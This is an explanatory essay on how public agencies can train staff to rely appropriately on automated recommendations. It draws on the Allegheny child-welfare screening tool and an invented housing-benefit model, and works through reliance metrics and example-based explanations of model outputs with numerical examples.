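# Training public-sector staff to understand AI decisions through examples and scenarios

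## How officials work with automated recommendations

Public agencies use software to help staff decide which benefit claims to check, which complaints to investigate and which families to visit. For each case, the software produces an automated recommendation, which is a score, a flag or a suggested outcome that an official may follow or reject. Officials need to know roughly what the system does and when to depart from it, and the second is harder. Agencies and researchers have tried to teach this with past cases, worked examples, practice on simulated cases and the internal screens that show the recommendations. Staff may enjoy such a course, or trust the tool more afterwards, without making better decisions.

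### Advising and deciding

An automated system decides alone when its output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. For example, a payment computer might cut a benefit because two databases disagree about a claimant's income. Other systems only advise an official, who reads the output, looks at the case and makes the decision. Training could help officials make better decisions only when the system is advisory, because otherwise they don't make the decision.

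Agencies cite this distinction when critics ask who is in charge. New York City's Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of child abuse and neglect, has six algorithms. The agency says they need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for employees to review and make no final decisions, according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, an article sharply critical of the agency. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an official who reviews cases in the order a system sets may never reach the ones at the bottom, and an official with a few minutes per case may simply accept the system's recommendation. How far a system only advises depends on what happens if the official does nothing and how much work it takes to disagree.

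### A referral in Allegheny County

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool, one of the most studied in the public sector, is a statistical model that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score represents the likelihood that a child will be placed outside the home within two years.

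Suppose a teacher phones to report that a pupil keeps arriving at school hungry. Under Pennsylvania law, if a report alleges abuse as the state statute defines it, the county must investigate, and the score plays no part in that decision. A hungry pupil is more likely a case of neglect, where the county can decide whether to investigate. Such discretionary reports made up about 82 percent of referrals after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

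*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how call screeners and supervisors use a tool that scores reports. A call screener takes down the allegation and gathers public records and the family's history before running the tool. The screener then recommends either screening the report in for investigation or screening it out. A supervisor receives the recommendation, the case report and the score, and makes the final decision. The supervisor may disagree with the screener, the score or both. If there is too little evidence to decide, the supervisor can ask the screener to find out more, for instance by ringing back a teacher who made the report. If the supervisor screens the report in, an investigator visits the home; otherwise, the report stays on record for future consideration.

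All this happens quickly. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the office. In a total of an hour and a half of observation, two of the supervisors made 14 decisions with the tool, or one every six or seven minutes.

The score comes from administrative records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) lists the inputs: past referrals, dealings with the courts, the jail and other county systems, and the child's birth record. The data cover parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators as well as the children. Race is not an input. Screeners can open the same records, but they may not have time to read them in detail or know how to weigh them. The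 tool calculates a score for every child in the home, but the screener sees only the highest. A comparable tool, tested in the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), showed workers each child's score, with the highest emphasised. It also showed a plot of how often children at each score entered foster care within two years, which can help a worker interpret a score such as 17.

At the two ends of the Allegheny scale, the screener sees a notice instead of a number, with a default decision already selected. The county has changed the cut-offs over the years. The ones below come from *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

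| Referral | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
| Score 1 to 12, all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate | No extra approval |
| Any other | The score | None | Does not apply |

Officials must take an extra step to let a high-scoring referral go but not to investigate a low-scoring one, so a busy office would probably drift towards investigating. The tool is still advisory because the supervisor can always reject its recommendation, but an official who does nothing about a high-scoring referral has in effect agreed to investigate the family.

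Only screeners and supervisors see the score. Investigators and the caseworkers who later work with the family never learn it, so it cannot directly influence what they find in the home.

According to public sources, the tool is still in use in 2026. On its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes it in the present tense as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. In a July 2026 article, Rittenhouse and colleagues name Version 3, which screeners began using in July 2019, as the most recent model. WESA (2023), Pittsburgh's public radio station, reported that the US Justice Department had taken an interest in the tool, at a time when critics feared that using data collected largely from poor people could automate discrimination against them.

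### What the score predicts, and how it can be wrong

A system's prediction target is the recorded outcome that its developers built it to predict, which may only be a proxy for what the official cares about. In Allegheny County, the target is whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates the referral. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that target because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

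Removal is a better target than re-referral, but it is still a stand-in for harm. The county's web page now describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood "of a child experiencing harm within two years", but harm and removal are different. Some children are harmed without any court hearing of it, and a removal depends on the investigator's findings and the judge's view of the case as well as on the danger to the child. Neither is the same as what the screener must decide, which is whether this report calls for a visit. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners and supervisors were aware of such mismatches and that this affected how far they relied on the score.

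A false alarm is a case that the system flags but where the outcome would not have occurred, and a missed case is one that it does not flag but where the outcome does occur. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that in Allegheny a false alarm can separate a family unjustly and a missed case can end in severe harm, including a child's death. Both are hard to count. Of the discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, the county investigated 44 percent, and a child was removed from home within three months in about 9 percent of those investigations. The other 91 percent were not all false alarms, because some investigations led to help for the family and some removals came later. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the referrals that supervisors screened out.

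Before they had the tool, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had made decisions about, whether or not the county investigated, so they had little chance to improve through experience. This is one reason to think cases with known outcomes might teach them something that daily work does not.

An override is an official's decision to depart from the automated recommendation. In an early study of the tool by Chouldechova and colleagues, summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins. That rate alone does not show whether the overrides were right. A good override usually rests on information that the official has and the system lacks. For example, a teacher might mention that a pupil moved in with a grandmother last week. Weighing the prediction against such knowledge is called critical use.

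Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the best-known worry about advisory systems. Kawakami and colleagues cite a long line of research in which people are often too reliant on wrong outputs or too sceptical of useful ones. Allegheny had an accidental test of this in the tool's first year, when a technical fault caused the screen to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that the screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen, better than the wrong ones they were shown. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services takes this as a sign that its staff do not rely on the tool too much. That seems fair for the staff as a group, but the screeners could look up much of the history behind the correct score. Officials who see only the number would have a harder time noticing that it was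 off.

Other child welfare workers may rely too little on the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. They said the algorithm put too much weight on history and certain risk factors and lacked context, though they did not object to algorithmic tools in principle. Their criticisms may well have been correct in many cases, but caseworkers could make the same criticisms of any score they found inconvenient, including a correct one.

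### An invented benefits system

Child protection cases are difficult to use in training because the right answer to a referral may never be known. An invented example with known answers is easier to reason about.

A hypothetical council pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. It uses a model to mark each claim as containing an error or not. The model was trained to predict the errors that staff recorded when they checked past claims. It marks a claim from a tenant whose working hours change every week as containing an error, because past claims with uneven earnings often did. The officer compares the tenant's wage slips with the declared income and finds that they agree. She overrides the mark, approves the claim and records her reason.

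The council tests the model on 100 claims whose correct answers a full check has already settled. The model is right on 80 of them, while an officer working alone, without the marks, is right on 70.

Suppose an official decides 100 cases with a model that recommends the right decision in 80 of them. Unaided, she would get 70 right. If she follows every recommendation, she will get 80 right but repeat all 20 of the model's mistakes. She can do better only by overriding more wrong recommendations than right ones, and nothing on the screen shows her which are wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is better than her own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse, so measuring it takes more than counting how often she agrees with the model.

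A model that is right in 80 of 100 cases can do different kinds of harm, depending on which mistakes it makes. If all 20 mistakes were false alarms, tenants with correct claims would wait for their rent money while officers looked for errors that weren't there. If all 20 were missed cases, the council would pay out wrong amounts and some tenants would later be asked to repay money. Officers may therefore need quite different habits when using two models with the same accuracy.

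### Knowledge, trust and decisions

A course for these officers might change what they know about the model, how much they trust it, or what they decide when they use it. The experience in Allegheny suggests that these need not change together.

The screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had received little training on the tool and did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighed them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to try to find out. Their trust was also shaky. Some felt pressure to follow the recommendations, and some felt that the county discounted their feedback.

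Their office's decisions had still moved towards the score. After the tool and the policies around it came in, discretionary referrals with low scores became less likely to be investigated and those with high scores substantially more likely, according to an evaluation that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services commissioned from Stanford University researchers. That comparison spans several years, other policy changes and the start of the pandemic, so the tool may not account for all of the change. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap between Black and White children in screening decisions narrowed after the tool arrived, mostly among high-risk referrals, where the default to investigate usually applies. Two of the three authors belonged to the team that built the tool, so their favourable conclusions call for some caution. Still, the pattern is consistent with the default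 changing what staff did without their understanding the model any better.

The reverse can happen in the council's benefits office, where an officer could learn that the model never sees wage slips, answer every quiz question about it correctly, and still accept its marks on tenants with uneven earnings because the queue is long. If a course raised her trust in the model, she would decide better on claims where she used to reject correct marks, but worse on the 20 where the marks are wrong. Neither her quiz result nor her trust rating would show which effect was larger. To find out, the council would have to give her claims with settled answers, show her the model's marks, and look at what she decides.

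## What appropriate reliance means and how to measure it

Once the council has recorded its officers' decisions on claims with settled answers, it has to turn those decisions into a measure of appropriate reliance. An officer can fall short by following wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or rejecting right ones (under-reliance), and the same officer can do both.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

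Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who doesn't trust her bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. The council can ask an officer about her trust, but it has to watch what she does to learn about her reliance.

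Agreement is how often the final decision matches the system's recommendation, and accuracy is how often the final decision is right. Both are easy to measure, but neither separates the system's influence from the official's own ability. An official who agrees with a correct recommendation may have worked out the answer before seeing the system's.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide each case twice, once alone and once after seeing the recommendation. They count only the cases where the first judgement and the recommendation differ. If the official was wrong and the system right, she should switch. If she was right and the system wrong, she should hold firm. Each situation has its own ratio:

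- Relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where she was wrong at first and the system was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where she kept the right answer ÷ all cases where she was right at first and the system was wrong

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance both run from 0 to 1 and are only meaningful together. An official who never changes her mind scores 1 on relative self-reliance and 0 on relative AI reliance. One who accepts every recommendation scores the reverse.

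The ratios leave out cases where the official and the system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or her own judgment. Leaving these cases out also separates errors where a wrong recommendation led an official to give up a right answer from errors she would have made anyway, which look the same in a case file. However, the ratios then miss any improvement on cases where both are wrong. These cases may be hard to catch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

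### The ratios on 100 claims

On the council's 100 test claims, the model is right on 80 and the officer, working without it, is right on 70. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Only the model is right on 20, and only the officer on 10. This example assumes the officer keeps her first answer whenever the model's mark matches it.

| Officer's first judgement | Model's mark | Claims | Finally right, before a course | Finally right, after a course |
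|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 82 |

Before the course, she switches in 14 of the 20 claims where only the model is right, so her relative AI reliance is 0.70. She keeps her own answer in 4 of the 10 claims where only she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 0.40. Her final accuracy is 78 percent, which is better than her 70 percent without the model but below the 80 percent she would have reached by accepting every mark.

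Now suppose the course teaches her that the model never sees wage slips, and she starts to trust the slips over the mark when the two conflict. She keeps her own decision in 8 of the 10 claims instead of 4. Her relative self-reliance rises to 0.80 and her accuracy to 82 percent, higher than either she or the model reaches alone.

Schemmer and colleagues give a general test for whether the official adds anything to the system:

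relative self-reliance × cases where only she is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the system is right

The left side is the number of the system's mistakes that she corrects, and the right side is the number of its correct answers that she rejects. Before the course, she corrects 4 mistakes and rejects 6 correct answers. Afterwards, she corrects 8 mistakes and still rejects 6 correct answers. With her relative AI reliance at 0.70, her relative self-reliance must be above 0.60 for her to outperform the system.

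They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results better than both the human alone and the system alone. The officer does not meet this strict standard before the course, even though the model helps her. Treating appropriate reliance as a matter of degree is more useful for judging a course. Training that raised officers' accuracy from 72 to 78 percent would spare some tenants a wrong decision, even if the model alone would have been more accurate.

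### What a single figure hides

Before the course, the officer's final decision matches the model's mark on 90 claims: 70 where they agreed from the start, 14 where she rightly switched and 6 where she wrongly switched. After the course, she wrongly switches on only 2, so the agreement rate falls from 90 to 86 percent. A manager who saw only this figure might think the course had put her off a useful tool.

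Another officer could get worse and still reach the same 86 percent agreement with the model. Suppose she still holds firm in 4 of the 10 claims where the model is wrong, but now switches in only 10 of the 20 where it is right. Only 74 of her decisions are then right, eight fewer than for the officer who took the course.

Accuracy would show that difference, but not what kind of mistakes an officer makes. If the course made her so wary of the model that she kept her own answer in 8 of the 10 claims but switched in only 10 of the 20, her accuracy would be 78 percent, the same as before the course. She would then need to learn when the model is right instead of hearing more about wage slips.

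Following a model's recommendations at a sensible rate and recognising which ones are correct are also different skills. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for lacking a formal statistical basis. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats difficulty in telling cases apart as a separate source of loss. It then compares people's results with what a fully rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task.

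Rough arithmetic on the benefit claims shows why the separation matters. Before the course, the officer sides with the model in 20 of their 30 disagreements. If she had picked those 20 at random, she would have been right on about 77 claims on average, barely fewer than her actual 78. She can hardly tell good marks from bad, and an officer who can't do that would do best to accept every mark. After the course, she sides with the model in 16 disagreements. Picking those at random would give her about 75 right answers on average, but she gets 82.

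Whether people can learn to tell the model's correct marks from its incorrect ones depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may be able to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors were random and undetectable, the officer should always follow either her own judgement or the system, whichever is more accurate on average. The council's model makes mistakes about tenants with uneven earnings, and the officer has their wage slips, so a course can teach her to look for these mistakes.

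### What the ratios show in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios by asking 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a model's advice. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model most. The model was 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time, because otherwise participants would have had little wrong advice to resist.

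The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 0.72 without them and 0.69 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlights had no detectable effect on trust, but people who trusted the model more were more likely both to switch to right advice and to give up a right answer.

When the advice contradicted them, people without highlights kept their first answer 72 percent of the time if the advice was wrong and 70 percent of the time if it was right. They seem mostly to have stuck to their first answer, which explains the 0.72 more simply than Schemmer and colleagues' view that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the figures were 69 and 61 percent, so those people may have been telling right advice from wrong a little. In both groups, final accuracy was only about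 55 percent. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so these results may not apply to officials who know their work.

Some studies combine following right advice and overriding wrong advice into one score, which can rise even when people override less of the wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single verdict and by 3.8 points when it came in parts. But people overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

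The ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested example-based explanations, which explain a system's output using other cases, and feature-based ones, which point to the facts about the present case that counted most. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 percent higher when people saw examples than when they saw only features. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation. These ranges are so wide that either effect could be trivial or large.

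Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how often each situation occurs. In the benefits office, relative AI reliance applies to 20 claims and relative self-reliance to 10, so a gain of 0.10 in the first would cancel out a loss of 0.20 in the second. In an office where the model was wrong more often, the same exchange could do harm.

### A first judgement and a known answer

To calculate the ratios, an agency needs to know what the official thought before she saw the AI's recommendation, and ordinary case files may not show this. In Allegheny County, for example, screeners run the tool before they make their own recommendation, so the recommendation doesn't show what they would have recommended without the score.

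Asking for a first judgement also changes the work. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already worked through a case may be less likely to over-rely on advice. They may also cling to their first answer, which could be why so few of the people judging hotel reviews switched. Officers tested this way would probably look more independent than they are on a busy day, when the mark is on the screen from the start. The researchers suggest instead using decisions that people made without advice to estimate what the officer would have decided. That leaves the task unchanged, but the estimate may be wrong for an individual officer.

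Another problem is that the officer's relative self-reliance is based on only ten claims, so a rise from four to eight could be luck. The council could pool the results of many officers, or choose claims that the model gets wrong. Choosing them saves time, but accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to accuracy at work. Officers who see the model get half the claims wrong may also learn to distrust a model that is usually right.

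Calculating the ratios also requires knowing the right answer. For the benefit claims, a full check can establish what a tenant earned and whether she declared it, but many public decisions have no comparable check.

### Child protection without a settled answer

Child-protection models predict removal from home, which is only a stand-in for harm. Suppose a teacher's report about a hungry pupil gets a low score, and the screener wants a visit anyway. The investigator finds that the family is short of money and arranges help with food, and the child stays at home.

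Whether this override counts for or against the screener depends on which outcome is used to judge it, and the formulas don't determine that choice. If the outcome is removal, the low score was correct and she under-relied on it, but if the aim was to find a child who needed help, she was right to override the score.

If the supervisor had screened the report out, there might be no outcome to use, because the Allegheny model predicts what will happen if the county investigates, and the county wouldn't have investigated. Leaving such cases out of the calculation would remove many of the decisions where the supervisor accepted a low score, including those where accepting it was a mistake.

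*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that strong performance on a recorded outcome is not enough to show that a model validly predicts the outcome people care about. The same is true of staff, since a course that improved both ratios as measured against removals would have taught screeners to anticipate removals. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) warns that tools built around a narrow outcome can shift the criteria people use. Scoring trainees on that outcome would probably add to the shift.

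*Better Together?* used hospital admissions for child injuries as an outcome measure, which depend less on the agency's own decisions. Researchers can use this better measure to compare large groups of children whose caseworkers did or didn't have a tool, but it can't show whether one override was right. A neglected child may never go to hospital, and a well-cared-for child may break an arm.

### Critical use

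In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose judging how officials use a prediction instead of comparing each decision with a right answer. Their standard is critical use, which means weighing the prediction against information the official has and the system lacks. They developed it for fields such as social work, criminal justice and healthcare, where the recorded outcome often fails to match both what the model predicts and what the official is trying to achieve.

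An official who does this needs to know roughly what the score predicts and which data go into it. She then looks for facts missing from the data and asks whether they make the outcome more or less likely, or matter to her decision for some other reason. The pupil's move to her grandmother's last week is one such fact. The family's earlier referrals are already in the score, so a screener who raises her estimate because of them may be counting them twice.

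Critical use can distinguish between decisions that the ratios count as the same. Suppose two benefits officers override the same wrong mark, one because the wage slips match the declared income and the other because she thinks the model is always too harsh. The ratios count both overrides as correct, but only the first officer has a method that will help with the next claim. An official can also use the model critically and agree with it, after looking for missing facts and finding none that matter.

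It is difficult to decide who relies on the AI appropriately. In their training experiment, Kawakami and colleagues found that practice made novices' disagreements with the AI more like those of experienced workers. Experienced workers are a sensible reference point, but they can share mistakes. Those in Allegheny had little training on the tool and, before it arrived, no feedback on how their cases turned out. Novices who come to resemble them have learned the office's habits, which may not be good.

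Assessors could read officials' reasons instead. The novices' explanations drew on the written case narratives, which the model didn't have, and that is some evidence that they used its output critically. But people can come up with a reason after they have decided. An assessor would have to check that the official named a particular fact, that the model lacked it, and that it was relevant to the decision.

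Staff may have views on what to look for. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a project in which Allegheny workers helped design training materials, partly to establish the training's goals and how to measure them. Staff know which facts tend to be missing from the records. But they also have an interest in a standard that their current practice already meets, so they probably shouldn't set it alone.

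An agency could test part of critical use without knowing any outcomes. It could write two versions of a referral that receive the same score but differ in one important fact that isn't among the model's inputs. An official who treats both versions alike is ignoring that fact. The test wouldn't show how much weight the fact deserves, which experienced people often disagree about.

Agencies should still check decisions against correct answers where these exist. An officer can reason carefully from a real fact and still be wrong more often than the model, and only this check would reveal it. The benefits office could use the ratios to see whether the officer's overrides are right, and her recorded reasons to help explain the ones that aren't.

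### What researchers measure now

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for peer-reviewed experiments from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 papers qualified. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on whether the recommendation and the final decision were right. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, including when the person and the technology agreed from the start.

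The table below lists some common measures, how many of the 22 papers used each one, and what result each would give for the benefits officer.

| Measure | Papers | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 | 78% | 82% |
| Agreement with the system | 8 | 90% | 86% |
| Share of disagreements in which she switched | 8 | 67% | 53% |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
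| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy where she and the system first disagreed | 5 | 60% | 73% |

Thirteen papers reported over-reliance, but the word has several meanings. Under the traditional view, before the course the officer over-relies on 16 of the model's 20 wrong marks, or 80 percent, including the 10 claims she would have got wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues would count the 6 right answers she gave up out of the 10 she could have kept, which is 60 percent. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the same 6 by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20 percent. An agency that compares its staff with a published over-reliance rate needs to check which denominator the researchers used.

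The people in these experiments were rarely officials. In 20 of the 22 papers they were lay people or crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, and in about 45 percent of the papers the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven papers used a simulated AI system. Most measured reliance in one-off interactions, which are weak evidence of how a screener relies on a tool after years of working with it.

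The field is probably somewhat larger than 22 papers, because Raees and Papangelis say they may have missed studies that use the term "appropriate trust". They also found that researchers pay less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance, and that most of the measures come from classification tasks with a fixed right answer. Much less of this research applies to work like child-protection screening, where officials may reject sound scores and nobody can be sure afterwards which scores were sound.

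## Explaining a decision through other cases

Showing an officer other claims next to the model's mark can help her tell good marks from bad ones. This is called an example-based explanation, and its cases can be real or constructed. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes the reasoning behind it as an inference that if one thing resembles another, it will probably have the same result. A doctor reasons this way when a patient's unusual cough reminds her of an earlier patient.

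The survey adds that examples make sense only if people can read the cases. A housing benefit claim with a handful of facts is easy to read, but a family's file with hundreds of records may not be. Trainers can use examples before staff start working with a system, though in the laboratory experiments below they mostly appear on screen when people are making a decision.

### Finding the nearest past claim

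A nearest neighbour is the past case most similar to the present one by a chosen measure. To find it, a programmer first turns each case into numbers. Suppose the council records how much a tenant's earnings vary from month to month, her rent and her number of jobs, and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, a £50 difference in rent would far outweigh a difference of one job, only because rents are larger numbers.

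A new claim has the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the tenant's earnings vary a lot, her rent is middling and she has few jobs. For each past claim, the computer takes the difference on each feature, squares it, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

squared distance = w₁ × (difference in earnings variation)² + w₂ × (difference in rent)² + w₃ × (difference in jobs)²

With all the weights at 1, claim A's squared distance is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. The table gives the rest.

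| Past claim | Earnings variation | Rent | Jobs | Full check found | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, weight 20 on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Error | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No error | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With equal weights, A is nearest, and the officer sees a precedent with an error. But someone at the council might think the number of jobs matters far more than the rent, because every extra job means another set of payslips to reconcile. If they give jobs a weight of 20, A's squared distance rises to 0.21, while B's and C's stay the same because both match the new claim on jobs. B is now nearest, so the officer sees a precedent with no error, even though the tenant, the model and the past claims haven't changed. The switch happens once the weight passes 15, where A's squared distance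 equals B's 0.16.

The result also depends on how many neighbours the officer sees. If she sees only the nearest claim under equal weights, the precedent suggests an error, but if she sees all three and counts them equally, they suggest no error by two to one. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise in *Comparables XAI*: averaging the neighbours' outcomes, with more similar neighbours counting for more. If each claim counts in proportion to 1 ÷ squared distance, the claim with an error accounts for 85 percent of the total under equal weights and 35 percent when jobs have a weight of 20.

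No weighting is correct in itself, and the one the programmer picks may not match how the model works. Suppose the model ignores rent. B differs from the new claim only in rent, so the model must give both the same mark, yet the equal-weights search still puts A first. A may be a useful precedent, but it doesn't show the officer why the model marked the claim. The exception is a system that itself decides by looking up nearest neighbours, because those neighbours are the reason for its decision.

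Categories such as occupation are harder to compare. A common method gives each occupation its own yes-or-no column, which makes a nurse exactly as different from a midwife as from a lorry driver.

### Typical, altered and influential cases

A prototype is a typical case that stands for a group, such as all the claims that the model marks as containing an error. One way to find prototypes is k-medoids, which *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, lists among its example methods. K-medoids picks a set number of real cases so that the remaining cases are as close as possible to one of those picked. If the council wanted a single prototype for A, B and C, k-medoids would pick A because its squared distances to the other two add up to 0.44, compared with 0.70 for B and 0.78 for C.

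Prototypes could show a new officer what the model usually marks, and the *EUCA* framework suggests that they can also reveal bias. If every typical marked claim came from a tenant with irregular shifts, someone should ask why. *EUCA* also warns that users may not appreciate the idea of a typical case, and an official deciding about one particular family might well object to it. Prototypes also leave out unusual cases, so some methods add what researchers call criticisms, which are real cases that the prototypes represent badly. An example might be a tenant who earns her whole year's income in one summer.

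A counterfactual example is a slightly altered version of the case for which the system would give a different output. A computer can find one by changing the claim's values, running the model on each altered version and keeping the smallest change that removes the mark. "Smallest" again needs a definition. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, note that developers often look for the fewest changed features. Suppose the mark on the new claim would disappear if earnings variation fell from 0.8 to 0.5, or if it fell to 0.7 and jobs fell from 0.2 to 0.1. A search for the fewest changed features would return the first version, while a search for the smallest total change would return the second, because its changes add up to 0.2 instead of 0.3.

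An altered claim may describe a tenant who couldn't exist, such as one with varying wages and no job. The council could avoid this by searching its records for the most similar past claim that the model did not mark, though that claim will usually differ from the new one in more ways than an altered claim would. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) uses "natural" for such examples, which come directly from the training data. It also helps if the change is easy to understand. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people understood counterfactuals better when a category changed than when a number did.

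An officer can use a counterfactual to see what affects the model's output, but not to judge whether the mark is right. If she learns that steadier earnings would have removed the mark, she knows to look at the earnings, but she still has to compare the wage slips with the declared income.

Influential training cases are the past cases that contributed most to an output. The direct way to measure a claim's influence is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Suppose the model estimates the chance of an error on a new claim at 0.62, but at 0.48 when it is trained without an old claim, D. D's influence is then 0.14. If the model flags every claim above 0.50, it flags the new claim only when D is in the training data. Retraining for each of thousands of claims would take too long, so influence functions estimate the change without retraining.

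A training example can support a prediction or count against it. *AIDE* (2024) tested its method on a model that had learned to treat all French messages as spam. When the model classifies a new French message as spam, French training messages labelled "spam" should support that prediction, and French messages with the opposite label should count against it. An explanation that pointed to other messages would misdescribe the model. For the council, D might turn out to be a claim where a clerk mistakenly recorded an error. That would be worth knowing, but checking the old file is a job for the people who maintain the model, not for an officer with a queue.

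| Example shown | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | What happened on the most similar past claim? | Is that why the model marked this one? |
| Prototype | What does a typical marked claim look like? | Is this claim typical in the ways that matter? |
| Exception | Which claims don't fit the typical picture? | How should the officer decide them? |
| Counterfactual | What change in the data would change the mark? | Is the mark right? |
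| Influential training case | Which past claims pushed the model towards this mark? | Did staff record those claims correctly? |

### Two neighbours beside a prediction

Researchers were slow to test whether examples help people. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) reported no known methods for evaluating example-based explanations. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) later asked 26 people to think aloud while using nearest-neighbour examples.

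Half the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. The other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with a model's prediction. For eight of the cases, they also saw a feature-based explanation, with weights for the facts or words. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on 6 of the 16.

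| Task | Alone | Prediction and feature weights | Prediction and two neighbours | Model by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People who saw the neighbouring cases were more accurate than they or the model had been alone. Copying the neighbours' true answers can't explain this, because it would have made them right only 63 percent of the time on income and 60 percent on profession. When the model was wrong, people who saw feature weights were less accurate than they had been alone, while people who saw neighbours did about as well as they had alone.

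The paper also reports how often people changed their minds, so the two reliance ratios can be roughly calculated. Relative self-reliance was higher with neighbours than with feature weights, at 0.50 against 0.43 on income and 0.75 against 0.41 on profession. Relative AI reliance was lower, at 0.67 against 0.71 on income and 0.58 against 0.72 on profession. So the neighbours helped people keep right answers when the model was wrong, but also led them to reject some good predictions. Each ratio is based on only 14 to 24 decisions.

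The neighbours also helped when the participant's first answer and the model's prediction were both wrong, a case the ratios don't cover. Participants reached the right answer in 10 of 40 such decisions when they saw neighbours and in 3 of 47 when they saw feature weights.

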